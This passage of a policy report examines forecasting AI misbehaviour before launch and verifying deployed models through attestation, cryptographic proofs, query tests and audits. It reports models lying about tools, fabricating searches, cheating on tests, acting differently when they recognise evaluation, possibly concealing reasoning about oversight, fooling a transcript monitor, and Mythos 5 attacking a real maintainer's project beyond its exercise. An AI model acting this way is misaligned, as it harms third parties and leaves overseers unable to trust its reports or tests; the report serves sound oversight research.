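When a behaviour's real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. On forbidden content, the only category the challenging prompts cover, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) pooled over three launches, against 7 of 13 (54%) for the prompts. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. The models never failed the extremism prompts, so those prompts showed neither a rise nor a fall, which the study counted as a miss. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts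 in 7 of 10. Across all tracked behaviours that changed this much, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

The simulation did much less well against the assumption that nothing would change. It was closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4 and had no advantage overall. The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
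|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did best at predicting how often the model would lie about tools. That rate tripled, almost exactly as forecast. It did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, and the simulation also got the direction of the change wrong.

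Across 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes in the study, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the correlation arises from some behaviours always being common and others always rare. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

To decide which method had won overall, the study used a standard score for probabilities, the negative log-likelihood. If the forecast is p and the behaviour turns up in a share q of replies, the average penalty per reply is

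$$-\left[q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The penalty is smallest when p equals q. An error on a common behaviour adds more to the penalty than a proportionally similar error on a rare one. The simulation did better than the no-change assumption by about 0.00097 on lying about tools, but worse by 0.00100 on fabricated facts and 0.00057 on calculator hacking. These three behaviours dominate the total. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have done better overall.

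That makes the overall result fragile. OpenAI first recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. With the error, the simulation had a small, statistically insignificant lead, which disappeared once OpenAI corrected the figure. The simulation beat the challenging prompts on six of nine content categories, but OpenAI also corrected that comparison after seeing the outcomes and does not treat the result as confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not clearly beat either method.

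### What the errors mean for triggers

A forecast can go wrong because the simulator differs from the live product or because the new model's users have different conversations from the old one's. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again in the simulator. Because the conversations were the same, any gap between the simulated and live rates of a behaviour had to come from the simulator. They then isolated the effect of the conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies to its own users with its simulated replies to GPT-5.2's users.

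The simulator caused most of the large errors. With a perfect simulator, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed it. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably more accurate.

A developer can look for this problem before launch by running its current model through the simulator and comparing the result with that model's known live rate. For harassment, the simulator put GPT-5.2 at 37.6 when the real rate was about 56. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. The comparison is a useful warning sign, but the correction is too unreliable to apply automatically. Across the nine content categories for which the study gives both figures, it helps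 in four, hurts in three and makes almost no difference in two.

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two of the real rate, and the other five were too low. With a trigger at twice the forecast, like the one in the illustrative condition, the average weekly count for all five would have exceeded the limit from the start. The margin therefore has to cover the forecast's likely error as well as the weekly chance variation calculated earlier. A wide enough margin for calculator hacking would have been useless because it would have let the rate rise twentyfold. An absolute limit would have been better.

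Even when a forecast is accurate, a trigger based on it can miss a large increase in bad behaviour. For lying about tools, a trigger set at twice the forecast would be about 396 cases per 100,000, six times GPT-5.2's rate, and would not have fired when the behaviour tripled. The parties therefore still have to decide before release whether the forecast rate is acceptable.

Rates also change while the model stays the same. For the typical behaviour, the study found more variation during one model's time in service than between successive models, though for the quarter of behaviours that varied most, rates varied more between models. The comparison is rough because OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those periods, and it excludes GPT-5.4, which had too few weeks of data. Still, a rise in the weekly count may well be unrelated to the model.

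When the count rises, the developer can look for the cause by running the simulation backwards, with the old model answering the new week's conversations. If the old model's rate has also gone up, the users or the product have changed. If only the new model's rate is up, the model is the likelier cause. This check takes some computing time but doesn't put any user on an outdated model. As a less demanding precaution, the study also suggests basing forecasts on the most recent conversations instead of several months' worth.

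### Forecasting from public conversations

Only the developer has its users' recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

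Forecasts from WildChat were more accurate than the age of its data would suggest. In the main study's version, they were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In tests using WildChat, GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, did it at about the same rate as in real use. But some forecasts were much further off than the average, and Sheahan and Carroll had to allow for errors of up to a factor of 11 in either direction to cover 95% of their forecasts.

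Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error on dishonesty and similar behaviours slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it became about three times larger.

The public data were least accurate for behaviour connected with agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for six such behaviours about 37 times as large as those for the rest. This figure seems inconsistent with the much smaller averages they give elsewhere, but their statistical score also shows a significant gap. Most WildChat conversations are very short, and 3% consist of a single greeting. An outside auditor could use these conversations to question a developer's forecast for ordinary chat, but hardly for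 an agent that works in someone's files for six hours.

### Models that recognise a test

A forecast may also fail because the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to judge whether each conversation was a test, searched the model's reasoning for statements that its conduct was being tested, and searched it for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how its work is graded or overseen.

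| Sign of awareness | Ordinary tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judges the conversation to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its conduct | 1.2–26.8% (tests of conduct only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within 2.6 times those in real traffic. This is probably the method's clearest advantage, and it makes sense because the prompts came from real users. Ordinary tests are recognisable by their exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

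Awareness of being tested can develop during training that has nothing to do with safety. OpenAI studied a period of training that made its o3 model more capable, and found that the share of conduct tests in which the model mentioned being tested in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. Earlier work had found that such reasoning changed how often o3 misbehaved.

Later training may hide the problem instead of removing it. In a test that tempts a model to falsify records, the share of runs in which o3 reasoned about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time OpenAI deployed it, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. A low score on the table's last two measures will therefore mean less if future models reason about tests without putting it into words.

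The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether recent Anthropic models would sabotage safety research. It wrote that it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised that they were being tested.

### Replaying the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. The model went beyond the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

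The model had described its targets as part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped it from attacking. They went back to the point just before the attack and edited the summary of earlier work that the model was continuing from, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a closed simulation. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

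After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds. It still attacked in every observed run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. For some of them, the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers worded the question.

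This result casts doubt on any test that asks a model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young had already argued that questionnaire answers do not capture the safety of AI agents, and here the answers and actions came from the same model in the same situation. A deployment condition for an agent should be based on what the agent does over a long task.

But the replays were also simulated, and some of the models recognised this. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, and they think this may be partly because it suspected its conduct was being tested. A model may therefore get a clean result because it recognised the test, not because it would behave well in use.

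They advise treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 also said this when it was on the real internet, so the claim is little reason to discount the behaviour. The advice helps an evaluator decide whether to worry, but it doesn't supply a rate to use in a trigger, because nobody knows how often customers' work would put a model in a similar situation.

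### One attempt and many

Some tests overstate how dependable a model is because they give it only one try at each question. Suppose a model gets a task right 95% of the time, independently on each try. A customer who runs the task once every working day for two weeks, ten times in all, has a 40% chance of at least one failure.

A single test run can be a poor guide to a model's conduct. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet access. In one of them, an unreleased research model realised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same run, it kept attacking most of the time. An evaluator who saw only the original run might have concluded that the model stops when it realises a target is real. A finding about how a model tends to behave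 therefore needs many repeats of each situation, and any deployment condition based on it should state how many.

Capability test results can also be too low or too high for a model in use. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the usual caps on computing power in agent tests affect how capable the models appear. If a customer can run an agent ten times longer than the evaluator did, the result may be too low for that customer. A usage cap based on a capability test should therefore limit running time to what the evaluator tried, or the evaluator should test the longest runs customers are allowed. The institute also found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, which could make scores too high.

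### What forecasts miss

**Rare failures.** If a simulation of 100,000 conversations turns up one failure, the estimated rate is 1 per 100,000, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000. A simulation that turns up none is even less informative. A larger sample helps with failures that are rare in ordinary situations, but many of the worst failures are common responses to rare situations. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from training and testing and found no other incidents as severe as the four it already knew of. Yet when it recreated elements of those incidents in a hacking task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

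Random sampling will rarely find a failure that occurs only in a rare situation, so evaluators have to think of the situation and build it. They can then estimate how often the model fails in that situation, but to predict how often it will fail in real use, they also have to guess how often the situation arises, and that guess may be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

**New tools.** Old conversations contain no examples of users working with tools that did not exist yet. Even with familiar tools, the simulator has to invent the results, because an unreleased model can't safely work on live systems. Williams and colleagues tried to improve the simulation using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model simulated the tools. It had the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services.

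They then showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5% of the time with all the additions, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The same model also misbehaved at similar rates in the full simulator and in real sessions. These results are encouraging for coding at OpenAI, where the researchers had the files, but a hospital's records or a customer's email account would be harder to copy.

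A model's overall rate of misbehaviour can rise after deployment because people use it for different work, even if it behaves exactly as predicted in each kind of work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misleads users in 5 of every 100,000 ordinary chats and 200 of every 100,000 agent tasks. If agent tasks make up 2% of use, the overall rate is 8.9 per 100,000. If the new model is good enough at agent tasks that their share grows to 10%, the rate nearly triples to 24.5. A trigger based on the total alone would therefore penalise the developer for the growth in agent tasks. Forecasting each kind of use separately, and recalculating the expected total every week from the current mix, avoids this problem.

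This doesn't work for uses that nobody has thought of. People who want to misuse a model may also start using it only after they hear what it can do, and they will try things that no earlier user tried.

### The case for leaving tests out of it

Sceptics can point out that tests failed in the cases that mattered most. Anthropic, which has a large team for this work, writes that its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never given its models a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. It has since added one and expects that other gaps remain. It calls building tests that represent how a model behaves in use "an open research problem".

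Newer models do better on the added tests. In the hacking task that Mythos 5 failed about 80% of the time, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 failed in roughly 30% of runs. But they did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody can convert that 30% into a rate for real work. UK AISI considers finding out whether a model will misbehave a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

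On this view, a condition should call for precautions that work whatever the model is like. It might require that test machines have no route to the internet, that a monitor can stop an agent before a harmful action, and that the first release is small. A regulator can inspect a network connection without predicting how the model will behave. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents.

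Most precautions need testing too, which weakens this position. Anthropic found that its live monitors would have caught the behaviour in the Mythos 5 incident, but that one of its monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed it, because the model's reasoning led that monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The claim that a monitor will catch 95% of attacks is also a prediction from a test. Isolation is an exception, but only while the developer is testing the model, because customers want agents that can reach the internet.

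Supporters of forecasting argue that forecasts can be scored against what happens after launch. If OpenAI predicts 1.7 cases and gets 35.2, everyone can see the error, find its cause and widen the next margin. A system card that describes a model as "improved" on a set of difficult prompts can hardly be proved wrong in this way. After enough launches, regulators would have a record of how well tests predict behaviour in use, like the record drug regulators use to judge surrogate endpoints.

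The reply is convincing for frequent behaviour in ordinary chat. Lying about tools happens hundreds of times in 100,000 replies, so a bad forecast shows up within days, and the harm is usually limited. For something that happens once in 10 million sessions, there may never be enough cases to check the forecast, and accurate forecasts of harassment are little evidence that forecasts of attacks on strangers' computers will be accurate too. The sceptics have the stronger argument here, and conditions should require safeguards and access limits even when the tests find nothing.

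### Forecasts that would settle it

A few years of published forecasts could resolve the disagreement about frequent behaviour. To be useful, the forecasts would need some features that the GPT-5.4 trial lacked.

- **A fixed date.** The developer publishes the forecast before release, together with the version of the simulator that produced it. If it improves the simulator later, it scores both versions.
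- **A range.** If developers give a 90% range for each of 20 behaviours at five launches, about 90 of the 100 ranges should contain the real rate. If only 60 do, triggers need much wider margins.
- **A comparison with no change.** For the 11 behaviours in GPT-5.4 whose rates moved by at least 1.5 times, the simulation beat the previous model's rate in eight. A coin would do that well about 11% of the time. If the simulation's true success rate is around 73%, it would take some 27 independent comparisons to have a good chance of showing that it beats a coin. Behaviours at one launch share the same simulator and so are not independent, which probably means five or six launches.
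- **Agents.** Williams and colleagues include forecasts of GPT-5.5's misbehaviour in coding work by OpenAI's own staff. Publishing the outcomes would be a good start, followed by forecasts for customers using a tool that the previous model did not have.
- **Other developers.** All of these results come from one company and one family of models. WildChat would let outsiders make rival forecasts for any company's chatbot, provided the company then published the real rates.
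- **Planted opportunities.** For dangerous conduct, a developer could put harmless chances to break the rules into its staff's real sessions, such as a password that opens nothing. It would forecast from its tests how often the model takes them. A model that behaves in tests and takes the password at work would confirm the sceptics' main fear.

If forecasts made on these terms still predicted no better than the previous model's rate, drafters should stop basing triggers on them. They could instead set the limits using the first few weeks of capped live use, though the cap would be the only protection during those weeks.

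## Whether outsiders can verify a claim about a deployed model

Basing a limit on the first weeks of live use requires trusting the developer's account of those weeks. Suppose the developer reports that its model misled users about tools in 20 of 200,000 sampled conversations, exactly as the tests predicted. Outsiders can send the model questions and read its answers, but they can't see which model is answering, what instructions it received or how the developer drew the sample.

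The claim that a released model behaves as tested has three parts: the company is running the model it tested, it is using the same instructions, filters and tools around that model, and the behaviour occurs at the stated rate. The product's name doesn't establish any of these. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o while changing both the model and the system prompt within days.

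No single method checks all three claims cheaply.

| Method | Same model? | Same surrounding system? | Stated rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by secure hardware | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Only the parts inside the hardware | No |
| Cryptographic proof of a reply | Yes | Only the parts the proof covers | No |
| Statistical test through queries | Often, given a reference copy | Not separately | No |
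| Graded sample of logs | No | No | Yes, if the logs are complete |
| Auditor inside the company | Yes, partly on the company's word | Yes, partly on the company's word | Yes, with access to logs |

### Attestable audits

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area with encrypted memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter it. The processor can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program and model it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses such hardware to connect a test result to the model that later answers users. The protocol relies on hashes, short fingerprints of a file that change if the file changes.

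1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
2. A secure machine starts from a published program. Its chip signs a hash of that program, and both sides check the signature with the chip maker's public key.
3. The developer sends the model to the machine in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the tests. Neither sees what the other sent.
4. The machine runs the tests and produces one overall result. It signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.
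5. Later, a user connects to a secure machine that serves the model. This machine compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the prompt, the reply, the model and its test result.

The developer never sees the test questions, so it can't train its model on them, and the auditor can't leak the weights because it has no access to them. A user who gets a harmful reply can take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence of which model produced it, so the company can't blame a different model.

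The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's secure hardware, which lacked the graphics processor (GPU) that large models normally run on. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU, so a 400-token answer would take more than three and a half minutes. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a GPU and leaves out the extra cost of the secure area. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with secure features could reduce the overhead to about five times.

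Users of this scheme have to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was also the cloud provider. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Running the same audit on several makers' machines helps, because anyone faking a result would have to compromise all of them, but it also gives a thief more places to steal the model from.

The largest models are also difficult to verify because they need many GPUs, and the secure GPUs available when the paper appeared could not work together. The protocol therefore allows a developer to audit a compressed copy and deploy the full model. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the full-precision version scored 58.9%, though the two also differed in how much text they could process. A difference like that would far exceed a limit of 20 cases per 100,000, so a deployment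 condition should require the developer to test the version it sells.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the size problem by checking only samples. The provider runs the model at full speed on ordinary machines, splits its layers into blocks, and sends the client hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. Afterwards the client picks a block at random, and a secure machine recalculates it from the stored numbers and reports whether the results match. The provider can't know in advance which block the client will pick, so it has to compute every block honestly.

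A small number of checks is often enough to catch a company that cheats. If the company answers 1% of requests with a different model, and every check on such a request exposes the switch, then by the rule of three about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching it.

Attestation can also cover the second claim, but only for parts that run inside the secure area. The developer would have to put the system prompt, filters and tool settings there and give their hashes to the auditor. Web search would run outside the secure area, and its results change daily. Every edit to the system prompt would change its hash, so even an emergency fix would fail the user's check unless the condition included a plan for permitted changes, like those the FDA uses for medical devices.

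### Zero-knowledge proofs

A proof of inference relies on mathematics instead of trust in a chip maker. As *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains, the provider first publishes a commitment, such as a hash of the model's weights. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. A proof that reveals nothing else about the weights is called zero-knowledge.

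The provider writes the whole calculation as a very large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate numbers. The checker then tests random combinations of the equations. If one step is wrong, the combined equations will almost certainly not hold, so the checker doesn't have to redo the calculation.

These proofs used to be practical only for small models. The largest complete block measured in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) was far smaller than a GPT-2 block. Two systems from November 2026 handle models of a useful size. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one and compares it with FlashProve, which Anthropic built. The FlashProve timings below come from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method.

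| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters |
| Time to prove | 92.5 seconds for a 4,096-token sequence | 58.8 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt |
| Time to check | 19 seconds | About 21 seconds |
| Size of proof | 135 MiB | About 19 MB |
| Hides the weights? | No | Yes |
| What a proof covers | The whole reply, including random choices of words | One token by default |

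Producing a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts the slowdown for earlier systems at roughly 10 to 1,000 times. No company will accept that delay for all its replies, but an auditor needs proofs for only some of them. Sable costs 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request at public prices, so the 300 random checks calculated above would cost about $19. Proving all 200,000 conversations in the weekly sample would cost about $12,800. Proofs for a larger model would cost more.

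However, proving the whole weekly sample would be a mistake for a closed model, because each of these proofs reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights entirely. A developer with a secret model needs a system like FlashProve, which is slower for a single answer and checks less. It does not check the random choice of words or whether the provider cut a reply short.

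The proofs also apply to a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds numbers differently depending on how many requests the machine is handling, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This version's most likely next token differs from the original's in 13.7% of places, and it scored 81.8% on the knowledge test, against 83.2% for the original. A developer would have to rerun its safety tests on the whole-number version and then sell that version.

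In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, tries to avoid this by proving replies from a model as companies already serve it. The proof is also meant to cover the hidden prompt and the amount of reasoning the customer paid for, which would make it the most direct check on the second claim. But proving a run of a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, and part of the argument that the proof does not reveal confidential information is unfinished.

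Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a faster but less certain check. The provider commits to the value of every artificial neuron. The checker starts from one random output and works back to the input, checking one neuron per layer against the neurons that feed into it. Checking single neurons at random worked badly, because two models often differ only in their later layers. The method takes milliseconds instead of minutes, and it caught every substitution by a model that behaved very differently. Its guarantee does not extend to models closely related to the tested one, which limits its use for enforcing deployment conditions. A developer who quietly breaks a condition is likely to be running such a model, as OpenAI was in April 2025.

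### Tests that need only queries

Outsiders can also look for a substitution without any help from the provider. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, send 200 ordinary prompts to a service and run their own copy of the advertised model on the replies. For each token, the copy gives a surprise score, which is high if the copy would rarely have chosen that token. They then calculate

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

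where s is the surprise at each token, H is the surprise the copy would expect on average, and σ² is its variance. A reply from the right model should have a z near 0. One above 3 is suspicious.

Honest companies run the same model with different settings, for example to make its wording more varied, and this shifts all the scores together. The test adjusts for the shift, then counts the replies that still score above 3. In most of the experiments, the test needed between six and nine such replies out of 200 to raise an alarm.

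If a provider secretly sends 10% of requests to another model, the test detects it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations that Mei and colleagues tried. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU. They also calibrated an older method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), to tolerate the same range of settings an honest provider might use, and it then detected nothing when 10% of requests were diverted.

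Detection is again weakest when the substitute is closely related to the model it replaces. When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate was between 33% and 69% in three of the four settings. In the fourth, it never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies swapped. A regulator checking whether a company has substituted a slightly different version would therefore learn little from a test that detects no change.

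False alarms also matter if audits are regular. Among 26 honest services, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9% per audit, and most of the others were below 1%. At 6.9%, a company audited weekly would have a 98% chance of at least one false accusation in a year.

The test reacts to the surrounding system as well as the model, so an alarm doesn't show whether the provider changed the prompt or the model. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt. When replies were short, it also passed services that had heavily compressed their model.

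The auditor also needs the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of Qwen and Gemma, which Mei and colleagues used. For a closed model, the developer would have to give the auditor a reference copy or put one in a secure machine. Even then, a match with that copy would show only that the developer is running the model it supplied.

### How many queries it takes to measure a rate

Outsiders cannot use any of these methods to learn how often a model misbehaves. Even when the model and the system it runs in are both genuine, the model can misbehave more often than its developer reported.

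Suppose the developer claims 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, and an outsider suspects 20. The outsider wants at most a 5% chance of a false accusation and a 90% chance of detecting the higher rate. With p₀ = 0.0001 and p₁ = 0.0002, the number of queries is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.645\sqrt{p_0} + 1.282\sqrt{p_1}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} \approx 120{,}000$$

The exact Poisson calculation gives about 124,000. The outsider would expect 12 failures at the claimed rate and 25 at the suspected one, and would reject the claim if there were 19 or more.

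That assumes a perfect grader. With the imperfect grader described earlier, the measured rates would be 19 and 28 instead of 10 and 20, and telling those apart takes about 240,000 queries.

For short chats, money isn't the main obstacle. At the highest fees Mei and colleagues recorded, 124,000 queries would cost about $100, though a leading model would cost more. Testing agents could cost much more. If a long session costs $2 (an invented figure), one measurement of 124,000 sessions would cost about $250,000 and cover only a single period.

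Choosing which prompts to test is harder. The failure rate a developer claims depends on what users type, which an outsider doesn't know. Even forecasts based on public chat data were off by more than a factor of two on average, and the outsider is trying to detect a doubling. If an outsider finds 25 failures, the developer may have been dishonest, or the test prompts may have been unusual.

The developer might also notice the test. Anchuri and colleagues mention the risk that a provider uses a biased model for customers and switches to a fair one during an audit. The 2025 rank-based test therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, and 200 such queries are much easier to hide than 124,000.

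Access to logs removes most of these difficulties. An auditor who can draw 200,000 real conversations at random has enough of the right prompts, and the company can't treat those conversations differently, because the auditor chooses them afterwards. The company could still have removed the worst conversations before the auditor drew the sample.

An auditor can check whether a company has deleted conversations from its logs by holding some conversations under ordinary-looking accounts and then searching the logs for them. If the company has deleted 1% of conversations at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 planted conversations will be missing. A dishonest company would delete bad conversations rather than random ones, so the planted set should include many in which the model misbehaved. The auditor would need prompts that often provoke the misbehaviour, because getting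 300 failures at the normal rate of one in 10,000 would take about three million queries.

### What privacy rules out

A company can't simply publish its users' conversations, and removing names isn't enough when people describe their illnesses or marriages. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that privacy law limits access to some datasets. Even the developer's own graders may not see every conversation, and checking a limit on a sample doesn't show whether it holds for users the sample leaves out, such as the business customers in OpenAI's forecasting study.

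Auditors can still get much of what they need without taking data away, by working on the company's premises or on machines it controls and monitors. In principle, a secure machine could also run the grader over the logs and release only the counts, with an attestation that it used the right grader. OpenMined, which makes software for this kind of work, has tried protected evaluations on secure GPUs with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in public use.

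Counts alone can't show whether the grader was right, so someone bound by confidentiality has to read the flagged conversations, with personal details removed where possible. Wang's design can prove which model answered a prompt while hiding the prompt from the auditor, but judging whether the model misled a user requires reading what the user asked.

### Four levels of assurance

Most current evaluators have far less access than this. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which specify how far readers can rely on an audit. Their cost figures are their own rough estimates, and their dates for the two highest levels assume that heavy investment starts soon.

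| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through queries, with filters on or off; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
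| 3, high | Several years | All models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus attestation by hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends the first level for all leading developers and the second, soon, for the most advanced. The difference matters for deployment conditions because first-level auditors mostly accept the company's word that it is running the model they examined, while auditors at the second level and above confirm it. Even the second level is designed to find mistakes and carelessness, and could miss determined fraud. If a condition limits how often a model does something, the audit contract should also give the auditor a random sample of users' conversations.

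A sound audit can still mislead if the system audited differs from the one in use. The company might run a riskier version of the model for one customer, or relax a filter the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A company should no longer be able to cite an old result to show that it meets a deployment condition once it changes the model, adds a tool or alters a filter setting.

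Practice at the end of 2025 fell well short of this. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer. They tested once, under confidential contracts, and depended on the company's goodwill to be invited back. According to the paper, METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk was one of the first audits to reach even the lowest level. Several of the paper's authors work for model evaluators, including METR, that would gain business from the scheme, but the paper's description matches what was said at the NIST workshops.

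Access has improved since then. Outside assessors now work inside OpenAI, and METR reads redacted parts of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps in coverage, and OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Nobody could have found those gaps by sending queries to ChatGPT. The companies hiring auditors under the White House accord have not yet shown how much access those auditors will get.

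### Whether to write only what a machine can check

One response to these difficulties is to limit conditions to what outsiders can verify technically, such as the hashes of the model and system prompt and the number of sessions. The best argument for this is that a limit nobody can check, such as one on how often a model lies about tools, rewards dishonesty, because only honest companies bear the burden of meeting it. Such a limit may also reassure the public when nobody knows whether it is being met.

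But this approach would leave out most of what people want conditions to cover. A company could serve exactly the model and prompt it tested, with every hash matching, while the rate of sycophancy doubled because its users had changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to read, and a rule like this would require them to do so.

The reply is that society has long governed businesses that outsiders can't see into, and has done so without mathematical proof. Financial auditors read confidential accounts, test samples and publish an opinion that investors rely on without seeing the evidence. If a company refuses to show the auditors something without good reason, they can draw a negative conclusion. Liability also gives the company a reason to be careful.

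Outside oversight has also failed badly. Enron and Wirecard both had auditors, and regulators let Boeing certify much of its own work before the two 737 MAX crashes. Brundage and colleagues cite all three as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients and regulators who defer to the company. Liability works less well for chatbots than for plane crashes because a user may never find out that a chatbot made up a web search, and so would have no reason to sue.

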